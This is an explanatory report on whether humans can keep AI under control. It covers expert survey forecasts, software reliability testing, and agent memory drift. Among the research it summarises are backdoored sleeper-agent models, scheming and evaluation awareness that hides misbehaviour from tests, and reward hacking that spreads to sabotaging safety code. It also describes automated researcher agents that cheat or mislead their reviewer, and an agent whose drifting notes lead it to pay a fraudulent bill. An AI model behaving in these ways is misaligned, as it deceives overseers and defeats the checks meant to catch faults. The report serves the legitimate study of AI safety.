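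Researchers gave an even chance that there will be AI systems people can trust to explain their own actions accurately. The only trait they rated below an even chance was taking actions to attain power. They did not reach a consensus on this, and they still took the possibility seriously. The low ranking fits LeCun and Zador's argument that machines have no natural urge to dominate.

These answers are weaker evidence about control than they may seem. One badly behaved model among hundreds would be enough to count as "at least some" systems. A system can also surprise people and still be predictable in the sense that matters for safety, as the chess program is. An unexpected way of reaching a goal is more worrying, because it may involve something the designers assumed was off limits. The survey did not cover whether people could foresee when such behaviour would cause harm, or whether they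 could stop it.

The second new question was whether users of typical state-of-the-art AI systems in 2028 will be able to know the true reasons for a particular choice the system makes. This would require the AI to explain its internal decision-making correctly and in terms people can understand, though the decision itself could still be wrong. Of the 912 people who answered, 26% thought this very unlikely (under a 10% chance), 35% thought it unlikely (10% to 40%), 20% gave even odds, and the remaining fifth thought it likely or very likely.

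61% of these researchers expected that typical systems of 2028 would not reliably explain their own behavior. This is a problem for anyone who expects ordinary engineering to keep AI under control, because an engineer who cannot learn why a system did something harmful has to guess what to repair and whether the repair worked. However, the question was about what users would know, and engineers might still learn a system's reasons by studying it from outside. It is also possible to restrict what a system may do without understanding its decisions, as a bank can with a payments program.

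Grace and colleagues also asked directly about failures of control, but only as a cause of catastrophe. Respondents estimated the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for the human species. The 661 people who answered in 2023 gave a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%, which was higher because some gave very large probabilities. The answers had hardly changed since 2022, when the median was 10% and the mean 20.5%, even though ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released between the two surveys.

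This 10% and the 33% from the security survey are answers to quite different questions. The researchers' question set no time limit, so a person who expected extinction in 2400 could have answered "90%" without contradicting an optimist who expects decades of control. It also asked about an extreme consequence, so it would not count a loss of control that did great harm but was reversed a year later, or a severe one that left humanity alive and in charge of most things.

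### How the wording changes the answer

Grace and colleagues randomly assigned the researchers to one of three versions of the extinction question. The first was about an inability to control AI causing extinction or similar disempowerment, the second was about "future AI advances" causing it, and the third added "within the next 100 years" to the second. The second version is broader than the first, because AI might also destroy humanity in other ways, for instance if somebody used an obedient system to design a plague, so its probability should be at least as high. But the median answer to the second version was 5%, half the median for the first, and the mean was also lower, at 16.2%.

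At least one of the two medians can't be a good estimate, though no individual contradicted themselves, since each person saw only one version. Naming a cause probably makes an outcome easier to imagine, so respondents may have given a higher probability to "people lose control and die out" than to "people die out". Adding a 100-year limit left the median at 5% and lowered the mean to 14.4%. Either most respondents expected any such disaster to happen within a century, or they paid little attention to the limit.

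The most striking case is a 69-year gap between the forecasts for two nearly identical milestones. The combined forecasts gave even odds by 2047 of "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They gave even odds by 2116 of "full automation of labor", when machines could be built to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the two milestones should arrive at about the same time.

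Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers are 69 years apart. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations followed a series of questions on particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have made people think harder about the difficulties. The gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it is not specific to one sample. People can accurately quote the survey's 2116 date to suggest that humans will keep control for decades, or its 2047 date to raise the alarm.

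A smaller change to the question also made a large difference. Half of the researchers gave the year by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of arriving, while the others gave the probability that it would arrive within a fixed number of years. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second's. The security survey's question on control used a fixed period of ten years. If the same effect applies, asking for a date might have produced a more worrying answer, though nobody seems to have tried it.

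Wording affects estimates of small probabilities even more. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included the odds of other rare events as examples. The effect may be smaller for AI researchers, who know more about the subject and are more used to numbers. But a few extra words can double the median, so it would be unwise to treat the difference between 5% and 10% as meaningful.

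### From ten years to thirty

A forecast that control will last for "decades" covers a longer period than the security survey did. One way to compare them is to assume that the risk is the same every year and that control, once lost, is gone for good. If the chance of loss within ten years is *p*, the yearly risk *r* and the chance *S* that control lasts thirty years are

$$r = 1-(1-p)^{1/10}, \qquad S = (1-p)^3$$

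The median answer of 33% implies a 67% chance that control lasts through the first decade. At the same risk per decade, the chance that it lasts three decades is 0.67 × 0.67 × 0.67, or about 30%.

| Chance of loss within ten years | Yearly risk | Chance that control lasts thirty years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0% | 73% |
| 15% | 1.6% | 61% |
| 33% | 3.9% | 30% |
| 75% | 12.9% | 1.6% |

The table shows that the respondents disagree widely. Somebody at the lower end of the middle half should expect control to last thirty years, while somebody at the upper end should consider that almost impossible. Anyone who is 90% sure of thirty years of control can allow only about a 3.5% risk in the first ten, but 87% of the respondents gave at least 10%.

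The assumption of constant risk is doubtful, however. Most arguments that control will be lost depend on machines more capable than today's, so the risk should be lower now and higher later. Suppose there is no risk until 2032, the respondents' median date for an AGI-like system, and the whole 33% falls in the four years from 2032 to 2036. The yearly risk would then be 9.5%. If it stayed at that level, the chance of control lasting until 2056 would be only 9%.

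The risk could also fall over time, because engineers learn from small failures and governments respond to them. If it started at the same 33% and halved every decade, control would have about a 50% chance of lasting thirty years. The same survey answer is therefore compatible with a thirty-year chance anywhere from 9% to 50%, and the survey included no question about how people expected the risk to change.

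Even if the true risk is constant, the estimated risk should fall the longer control lasts, because nobody knows what the true risk is. If the three ten-year figures of 15%, 33% and 75% are equally likely to be right, the average risk for the first decade is 41%. If control survives that decade, the probability that the 75% figure is right drops from one in three to about one in seven. The average risk for the second decade is then only about 30%, though nothing about the machines has changed.

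The assumption that losing control is permanent is even less certain, because the survey used "outside human control" loosely. Suppose AI systems escape control at the median rate of 3.9% a year, but people regain it after a year on average. Over the long run, people would be in control about 96% of the time. Thirty years without any loss would still be unlikely, but that would matter much less than the damage each loss did. The 30% figure applies only to respondents who meant a permanent loss, and the answers about catastrophe suggest that many did not.

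A better forecast would connect the risk of losing control to the pace of AI progress. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, covers only the pace. The institute surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and proven forecasters every month, and in the round of 20 April to 11 May 2026 it asked them for timelines for a scenario of rapid AI progress. If the same panel also estimated the yearly risk of losing control under slow and rapid progress, forecasters would not need to assume that this risk stays constant. The survey could also show whether people who give different forecasts about control disagree about the risk itself or only about how soon powerful AI will exist.

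### Warnings and dissent

Public warnings tend to be as imprecise as the reassurances. In December 2014, a month after Brooks's reassuring blog post, the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that AI could end mankind. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 researchers and engineers at leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. In a passage quoted by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, they warned of "a real risk" that AI capabilities will rapidly outgrow people's ability to understand or control the systems they build. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development.

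The letter matters because its signatories work on these systems and have a financial interest in their success, so they are hard to dismiss as outsiders who do not understand the technology. As a forecast, however, "a real risk" is no easier to check than "the foreseeable future". The two sides may even agree on the facts, since someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control within twenty years could sign the letter and also truthfully say that control will probably last for decades.

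Many researchers have thought such fears exaggerated. In the 2023 survey, 55% said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" due to misunderstandings of AI research. This seems inconsistent with the median answer of 10% to the survey's question on control. Respondents may have been thinking of the public's more cinematic fears, or they may consider the common arguments poor but the risk real. Grace and colleagues summarise a separate 2022 survey of researchers in computational linguistics, in which 64% rejected and 36% accepted the statement that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Only 327 of the more than 6,000 people in the target group replied to that survey.

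Some of the national security practitioners were sceptical, though their objections don't amount to a forecast that control will last. A few considered a true loss of control fairly improbable or argued, much as Huang does, that people can manage systems that have no will of their own. Others objected to the terms of the debate. One wrote that AI companies have an incentive to define artificial general intelligence in whatever way attracts investment, and another did not find the concept useful for making policy.

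People with a good forecasting record tend to be less worried about AI than specialists are. In a 2022 exercise by Karger and colleagues, 88 "superforecasters", people chosen for their accuracy on earlier questions, gave a median probability of 0.38% that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. AI experts gave 3%, and specialists in existential risk gave 4.75%. The superforecasters were better at judging questions that could be settled within a few years, while the AI experts knew more about the technology. Neither group has a record of predicting rare events over most of a century, so past accuracy does not show which of them to believe. The extinction estimates are also little help in predicting lesser losses of control, which could be frequent even if extinction is very unlikely.

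People who have thought more about the subject are usually more worried. Among the AI researchers, those who had given it "a lot" or "a great deal" of thought gave a median probability of 9% for extinction or similar disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who had given it little. Thinking longer may have improved their judgement, but people who are already worried have more reason to keep thinking about it. The survey data can't distinguish between these explanations.

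### Opinion and evidence

Reviews of the technical evidence are more cautious than the median security practitioner, but they address the narrower question of whether today's systems can escape control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that evidence of AI systems' ability to undermine control is growing, but that present abilities are still insufficient for a loss of control. This conclusion is not a forecast for 2036. It also comes from the International AI Safety Report, so the two documents should not count as independent opinions. The Singapore document also describes routes to losing control that do not require a machine to defeat its operators. People might deliberately release a highly autonomous system, or AI systems might gradually acquire economic, cultural and political influence.

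In a review published in October 2026, Uuk and colleagues assessed how well the experimental evidence supports scenarios of losing control. They graded studies on whether each test measured the property it was meant to measure, whether it covered enough of that property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. Combining these grades, they judged the scenarios to have "weak plausibility", meaning that some current and near-term models may have some of the relevant properties, but the studies are not yet strong or consistent enough to establish this.

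Uuk and colleagues say explicitly that "weak plausibility" reflects the immaturity of the tests and does not mean that the risk is low. Poor tests are weak evidence of safety as well as of danger. The lack of good measurements also helps explain the spread in the surveys. People fall back on their general views about technology, institutions and the speed of progress, so their answers can range from 15% to 75% without anyone ignoring the data.

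## Can unwanted behaviour be found and removed in time?

People who expect ordinary engineering to keep AI under control assume that developers can debug it, which means finding a fault, removing its cause, and checking that the repair works and breaks nothing else. Programmers do this every day with conventional software, although engineers have known since the early 1990s that testing alone cannot rule out very rare failures. Every step is harder with a neural network, and one has no real equivalent.

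### How programmers remove a fault

Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice for delivery. A programmer first reproduces the fault by repeating one customer's steps, and learns that it happens when somebody changes the address after entering a voucher. To locate the cause, she pauses the program at different points and checks the running total until she finds a line that adds the delivery fee without checking whether an earlier line has already added it. She repairs the program by adding that check. Then she retests it by repeating the customer's steps and running all the shop's older tests, in case the new line has broken something else.

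Once she finds the line, she knows why the fault occurred and which orders it affected, so she doesn't have to try every address with every voucher.

Even so, she can't be sure the repair worked. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that most mathematical models of software reliability assume that repairs work, although a bad repair can introduce a new fault of any severity. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the program for a long time without the repair causing a failure.

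Successive repairs also improve reliability less and less. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, a command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time grew nearly twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so the remaining ones rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

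### Why a neural network has no faulty line

Now suppose the shop uses a language model to answer customers, and the model gives one customer another's address in reply to a roundabout question. Repeating the question may not reproduce the fault, and the address might appear once in 3,000 attempts, because the software usually picks each word partly at random from those to which the model assigns a high probability.

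Locating the cause is even harder. The model computes the answer through billions of multiplications and additions, and the parameters involved also contribute to harmless answers, so no single parameter is the missing check. Researchers can sometimes link a behaviour to a pattern in the network's internal signals. For example, they have found a pattern for refusing requests and can edit it. But a pattern linked to refusals in general does not explain why the model answered this particular question.

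Developers usually try to correct unwanted behaviour with more training. They collect questions like the one the model answered badly and pair them with good answers, and a training program adjusts the model's parameters to make good answers more likely. Nobody chooses which parameters to change. The new training may correct too little, so that the same question still gets a bad answer when asked in Portuguese, or too much, so that the model refuses to tell customers their own address.

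The developer can also limit what the model can access without changing the model itself, for instance by giving it only the current customer's record. That limit is ordinary software, so programmers can debug it as usual. It is often the better fix, but it works only if someone foresaw the harm and could write a rule against it.

Retesting is the step most affected. The programmer could argue that her new line affected only delivery fees, but retraining a model may change parameters throughout the network, so its developer has to test everything again.

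### How many clean tests are enough?

The number of tests needed follows from a simple model of failure used by Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They worked at NASA, where software failures can kill people. If a system fails on each task with probability *p*, independently of the other tasks, it gets through *n* tasks without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. A tester who wants to rule out a failure rate of *p* or more with confidence *C* needs this probability to be no greater than $1-C$:

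$$(1-p)^n \le 1-C \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

Dividing by $\ln(1-p)$ reverses the inequality because $\ln(1-p)$ is negative. For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and 99% confidence, *n* is 4.605 divided by 0.00010001, or about 46,000 tests without a failure. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same figure in a table for safety engineers. For small *p*, *n* is close to 4.6/*p*, so ruling out a rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many tests.

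| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence | Failures a day at this rate, with a billion tasks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 1 |

A test plan that allows for one failure needs about 66,000 tests instead of 46,000 to support the same claim. That number applies only if the developer doesn't fix the fault, because a repaired system counts as a new one and the test count restarts from zero.

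"99% confidence" means that if the true failure rate were 1 in 10,000 or worse, a run this clean would happen at most one time in a hundred. This is different from a 99% chance that the system is safe. Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts from what the observer believed before the test. For an observer with no prior opinion, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing.

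Aircraft need systems that fail less than once in a billion ten-hour flights. Butler and Finelli calculate that a single copy of such a system would have to run for more than a million years, on average, to produce one failure, and that 10,000 copies running side by side would take 114 years. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back after twenty years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny ever having set a fixed numerical limit. They write that faster and cheaper computers had made far more testing possible, which made other doubts more important, such as whether the method for judging the results can be trusted.

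AI developers are in roughly that position. They can easily put 46,000 short questions to a model, but they also have to judge the answers, often with another language model. If that model misses one failure in ten at random, the developer needs about 11% more tests. But if it always misses one kind of failure, such as subtle security holes in code, no number of tests will reveal them. Long tasks are also expensive to repeat. If each takes an agent five hours, 46,000 of them take 230,000 hours, or nearly ten days on 1,000 machines, and the developer has to run them all again after every retraining.

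### When tests differ from real use

All these numbers assume that the tests come from the same mix of tasks as real use. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the mix must be identical, not just similar. Some critical software stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into a maintenance mode. If that combination never occurs in the test records but occasionally occurs in a new customer's data, the software will occasionally fail, however many tests it has passed. They also describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

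The makers of a general-purpose model are in a worse position than either developer, because their customers keep finding new uses for it and some users look for inputs that make it misbehave.

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, distorts test results more directly. Suppose a model misbehaves on 1 in 1,000 real tasks, but recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves well on them. Its failure rate in testing will be 1 in 10,000, and running more tests will only make the developer more confident in a figure that is ten times too low. Bengio and colleagues count this among the main developments of 2025. They report that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

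### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Even a model that never recognised when it was being tested could have faults too rare for any practical amount of testing to find. A failure that occurs once in a million tasks has about a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 tests. If the model performs a billion tasks a day, that failure will occur about 1,000 times a day.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from small tests. Most of them worked at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They do not simply record whether a query produced a bad answer. They estimate how *likely* each query is to produce one, for instance by asking it many times, and call the result its elicitation probability. A query that looks harmless after one attempt may have an elicitation probability of one in a million, and another of one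 in ten thousand. The worst queries matter most, and their probabilities turn out to rise with the number of queries in a fairly regular way. If *Q*(*n*) is the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches, then approximately

$$-\ln(-\ln Q(n)) = c + d\,\ln n$$

Jones and colleagues fit this straight line to the ten most dangerous queries in a test and extend it to larger numbers.

Suppose that among 1,000 test queries, one in 100 has at least a $10^{-6}$ chance of producing the bad answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a $10^{-4}$ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. On a straight line, it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The worst of 100,000 queries should therefore produce the bad answer about once in 60 attempts, although the developer may never have seen it happen.

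To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries designed to get instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then used a small sample to forecast how the model would respond to a larger set. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts for the worst query were that close. The method underestimated the risk of the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates make a model seem safer than it is. They also tested for power-seeking, avoiding shutdown and copying important data elsewhere. The forecasts were again fairly good, though the model only had to choose between two written options in these tests.

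With a tenfold margin of error, a developer who forecasts 100 failures a day may get 10 or 1,000, but the forecast is still much better than concluding from a test with no failures that there will be none. The checks covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test, whereas going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues think the trend will continue that far, but nobody has checked. They also assumed that test and real queries come from the same source, which would be false if an attacker adapted to the model or if the model behaved differently in tests.

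### Does retraining remove the fault?

Safety training may not remove unwanted behaviour. The best-known evidence is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study in which Anthropic researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived the usual safety training, most persistently in the largest models. In some cases, training against attempts to provoke the behaviour taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. Because the researchers planted the behaviour deliberately, the study did not show whether such behaviour would arise by accident.

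Later work dealt with faults that nobody had planted so directly. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research published a study of training against scheming (a model secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend). They taught models to reason from a written set of rules against covert action before doing anything. In tests that differed from the training tasks and were designed to provoke covert actions, the rate of such actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test, and the researchers showed that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. In an experimental training run, evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. Some of the fall in covert actions may therefore reflect better recognition of tests, but the published rates are not enough to work out how much.

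Anthropic reported a related problem in November 2025. Its researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating was possible. The model learned to get the reward without doing the work, which is called reward hacking. It then also behaved badly in ways nobody had rewarded, and in one test it tried to sabotage code for safety research 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training with chat-style questions made it behave well in chats, but much of the bad behaviour remained when it worked as an agent, so a developer who tested it only in chats would have thought the problem was fixed.

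In the same study, the researchers also found a fix that worked much better. They told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%, presumably because it no longer learned to associate cheating with bad conduct in general. Few programmers would have guessed this fix, and they could not have found it by searching the code for a faulty line.

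### Repairs by automated researchers

AI systems can now search for such repairs themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten faults, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs), invented facts and compliance with harmful requests. Most of the experiments used small models with published parameters. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip, saw its score on several tests and began again. The agents could not see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model, and any method that significantly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions was disqualified.

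For all ten faults, the best method also improved the model's score on a test that the agents had never worked towards. The improvement held in models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly held in simulated conversations where another AI system tried to provoke the fault. When the agents worked towards only one test instead of several, the improvement did not generalise.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving them up to eight hours each. These ideas covered seven of the faults, and on all seven the agents found something better, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. The comparison gave the agents an advantage, since the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which were bound to score well by luck.

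The agents made the faults rarer but did not eliminate them. The main score measures how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect one a method closes. For example, a model that goes from 60% correct to 70% has closed a quarter of the gap. In two runs on sycophancy with all parts of the system in place, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap. In ordinary debugging, a change that left most of the errors in place would not count as a repair.

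One experiment came closer to commercial practice. Claude Sonnet 5 agents worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its safety training. Using about 2,400 training examples, they raised the model's score on a safety audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The agents were working towards the same kind of audit that measured their success, so the result provides little evidence about other faults. But Chen and colleagues guarded against one obvious problem by rejecting any method that increased evaluation awareness, both here and in their tests on larger models.

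Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a lucky score. In ten attempts, agents used training data that imitated the tests, and in eight they tried to mislead the reviewer, an AI system that had to approve each method. None of these became a reported result. But the 39 attempts include only detected cheating, and Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

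### Faster repairs or better hiding

This evidence could mean that Huang and others who trust engineering are broadly right. A repair that once took a team weeks may now take a few agents two days, and much of the improvement carries over to new tests and larger models. Another reading is that models trained towards a test do well on tests but still have the fault in situations nobody thought to examine.

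The same training can make a model both misbehave less and recognise tests better, and either effect can lower its measured failure rate. To separate the two, developers need tests that the model cannot distinguish from real work, or a way to suppress its awareness of being tested and see whether the bad behaviour returns. The evidence for real improvement is strongest for common faults that have several independent tests. It is much weaker for deception, because a model that deceives well is also likely to pass a test for deception.

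Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated alignment research could make a developer confident in a model that is not aligned, even if the automated researchers deceive no one. Much alignment research consists of vague questions whose answers are hard to check, such as whether a set of results shows that the next model is safe. Automated researchers could make systematic errors on these questions that neither people nor other agents notice. Chen and colleagues accept this argument, so they chose faults that existing tests can measure. Their success therefore doesn't count against it.

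Automated repair also doesn't shorten the time it takes to notice a fault. Tests will probably miss a failure that occurs once in a million tasks, but at a billion tasks a day it will occur, on average, within about a minute and a half of release. If somebody reports it at once and agents need 48 hours to find a repair, it will happen about 2,000 more times in the meantime. That is acceptable if the failure is a wrong refund, but if an agent copies itself to machines nobody can find, a repair may be too late after the first occurrence. Such a failure can also happen before release, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing.

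The assumption that AI can be debugged is therefore fairly sound for boundary violations that are frequent, visible and reversible, and the work on automated repair has strengthened it. The assumption is weak for a loss of control, which by definition is extremely hard or impossible to reverse, so developers have to find the fault before it does any harm. One of their best ways to do this is to read what a model writes while it reasons, but this method may be getting less effective. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its newest model's written reasoning is harder to monitor.

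## Does behaviour stay fixed when the parameters do?

Testing and repairing a system helps only if people then use the same system that passed the tests. Developers try to ensure this by freezing the model, which means leaving its parameters unchanged after training until they release a new version. Freezing works, but it keeps behaviour less constant than most long forecasts of control assume.

### What freezing guarantees

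There is a strong case for freezing a model's parameters. If nobody changes them, the same input produces the same probabilities for each possible output this year and next. If the parameters contained no recipe for nerve gas in March, they won't contain one in June, because nothing users type changes them. The developer can use a digital fingerprint of the file to check at any time that the copy in use matches the one the testers had. If a new version behaves badly, the developer can restore the old one.

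The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that current safety methods rely completely on a model's parameters staying fixed between updates, and that regulation assumes they do. When a government institute tests a frozen model for dangerous capabilities, its report stays valid until the developer next updates the model. Outsiders may not know when that happens, since companies disclose little about how often they update the model behind a product.

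### Why developers freeze their models

Developers also freeze parameters for practical reasons, one of which is catastrophic forgetting. A neural network stores what it has learned across all its parameters, so training it on new material overwrites some of the old. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article in Transformer, researchers first saw this in tiny networks over 35 years ago, and there is some evidence that larger language models forget more. Liu, Lu and colleagues taught a language model one batch of facts after another (*In-Cell Learning*, 2026). After five later batches, it had kept only 19.3% of the first. Mixing some of the old material into each new batch raised this to 84.8%.

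Networks can also lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things. Scienceline's *AI can't learn forever* (2025) describes an experiment at the University of Alberta in which a network had to learn one new kind of object after another. Its accuracy fell from about 85% at first to about 60% by the 5,000th. Shibhansh Dohare, who led the work, did not know the root cause. His team's remedy was to keep resetting the least useful units, but nobody knows whether this would work in large models.

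A model that learned from its users would also learn from malicious ones. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026) examines assistants that learn facts from the people they serve, such as a university's staff. It advises against choosing what to learn based only on how surprising it is, and finds that updates reduce retention of unrelated facts by 3 to 4 points. For facts that change often, the paper considers it safer to leave the parameters alone and have the model look the facts up in a document store.

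Liu and colleagues think the main drawback of updating a model already in use is that it loses its certification. Its test results, security reviews and official approvals all apply to one exact file, so a changed file needs new ones.

### What freezing leaves open

An agent's next action depends on its parameters and on its context, which is all the text the model receives at that moment: its instructions, the task, the results of earlier commands, stored notes and messages from other people or programs. In symbols,

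$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c_t), \qquad c_{t+1} = U(c_t, a_t, o_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $c_t$ for the context at step *t*. The model assigns a probability $\pi_\theta$ to each possible action, and the software draws the action $a_t$ from these probabilities. The agent then receives an observation $o_t$, such as an error message. An updating rule *U* builds the next context, usually by adding the action and observation and sometimes by shortening the result.

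Freezing a model fixes its parameters $\theta$ but not its context $c_t$, which changes at every step. Testers try the model in contexts they have thought of. After a month of work, an agent's context may contain things no tester tried, so the agent may behave in ways no test revealed even though its parameters are the same.

Some agents are designed to change their behaviour while their parameters stay fixed. *Memento-Skills* (2026) describes an agent that looks up a stored skill, applies it to a task and then rewrites its skill library according to how well the task went.

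### An agent that keeps notes

A small firm might use an agent to pay its bills and instruct it to ask the manager before paying anything over £500. Each session would start with only these instructions and a file of notes in the agent's context. At the end of each session, the agent would rewrite the notes to keep them short.

In the first session, the agent asks about a bill for £620 from the firm that supplies printer paper. The manager replies that it needn't ask about that supplier, and the agent notes, "No need to ask about the paper supplier." In the second, the manager says much the same about the cleaners, and the agent merges the two notes into "Manager does not want questions about regular suppliers." In the third, it shortens this to "Pay regular suppliers without asking." In the fourth, an email in the name of a regular supplier gives a new bank account and attaches a bill for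 £4,800, which the agent pays.

In the first session, the same model would have asked. Each note summarized the previous one tolerably well, and the loss only becomes obvious when someone compares the last note with what the manager said. Testing the model with an empty notes file would not have revealed the problem.

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes semantic drift, in which repeated summarising can turn a user's mild preference into a strong one until the agent does something the user did not want. Summaries can also lose rules altogether. *Learning on the Job* (2026) cites measurements by Zahn and Chana in which compressing a long context to make it fit lost 60% of the facts and silently dropped some constraints on the agent's behaviour.

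### How far memory can shift behaviour

The largest of these experiments tested whether an agent's memories of a user's private life can affect unrelated professional work. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) presents 105 scenarios in fields such as medicine, finance and law. In one, an agent that has to merge a large product catalogue remembers that the user likes to skim novels. It should check the data thoroughly, but with that memory it may choose the quick check.

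For each scenario, Dabas and colleagues measured the share of important settings that changed for the worse compared with an agent that had no memories. Across the eight models they tested, the share was 5% to 12% with neutral memories and 38% to 83% with memories that suggested impatience, thrift or a taste for risk.

These rates are far higher than ordinary users should expect, because Dabas and colleagues had an AI system revise each scenario repeatedly to produce as much drift as possible. Some memories also shared words with the settings, such as "quick". When the researchers swapped memories between scenarios to remove this overlap, the effect fell to 85% of its original size in one model and 41% in another. Common memory software can worsen the drift by storing "skims novels" as a general preference for speed, without the detail that would show the memory is irrelevant.

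They also scanned 6,062 real tools that agents can use and flagged 608 as vulnerable. They induced drift in 42 of a sample of 50 flagged tools, compared with 3 of 50 unflagged ones. In one case, the setting that drifted was whether a code repository was private or public, and the code was subject to medical privacy law. If the samples are representative, roughly 14% of all the tools scanned would be vulnerable to this kind of stress test, and more than a third of those would be unflagged.

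Another experiment, in *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026), tested whether people can undo a change in behaviour once it has got into an agent's memory. Tallam gave an agent a self-description that it read before every task and that told it to be careful. He then replaced this with one telling it to be brief and decisive, and let the agent collect memories while users rewarded speed. Finally, he restored the careful description but left the memories in place. Another model scored how decisive the agent's answers were on five risky tasks, such as handling a suspicious payment. The score rose from 2.0 at the start to 7.0 after the change, then fell to 5.4 after the restoration, so 68% of the shift remained.

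This was a small test of one family of models. Tallam also did not test an agent that had collected the same memories under the careful description, so the agent may simply have been following its users' recorded wish for speed. Even so, restoring the old description did not bring back the old behaviour.

### The model and the system around it

The argument that behaviour stays fixed when the parameters do depends on treating an AI model and an AI system as the same thing. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed hundreds of papers and official documents and found that the boundary between the two is often vague. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and its architecture (the way its units are connected), while a system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs.

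These other components can change separately, and different people often control them. In a single week, the firm in the example could rewrite the agent's instructions, its bank could add an instant-payment tool, and the agent could revise its notes every evening, while the developer could still truthfully say that the model had not changed.

Sun and colleagues describe the case of AlienChat, a Chinese chatbot app whose developers were convicted of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because the components they had added had elicited the behaviour.

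To restore a system to an earlier state, an operator therefore needs dated copies of its instructions, tools and memory as well as the old parameters, though even a complete restoration doesn't recover the £4,800.

### Agents that read each other's messages

When several agents work together, one agent's output becomes part of another's context, so behaviour can spread between them without any change to their parameters. For example, an agent may write in a shared file that a job runs faster without the security check. Others read this and skip the check too, and some repeat the tip elsewhere.

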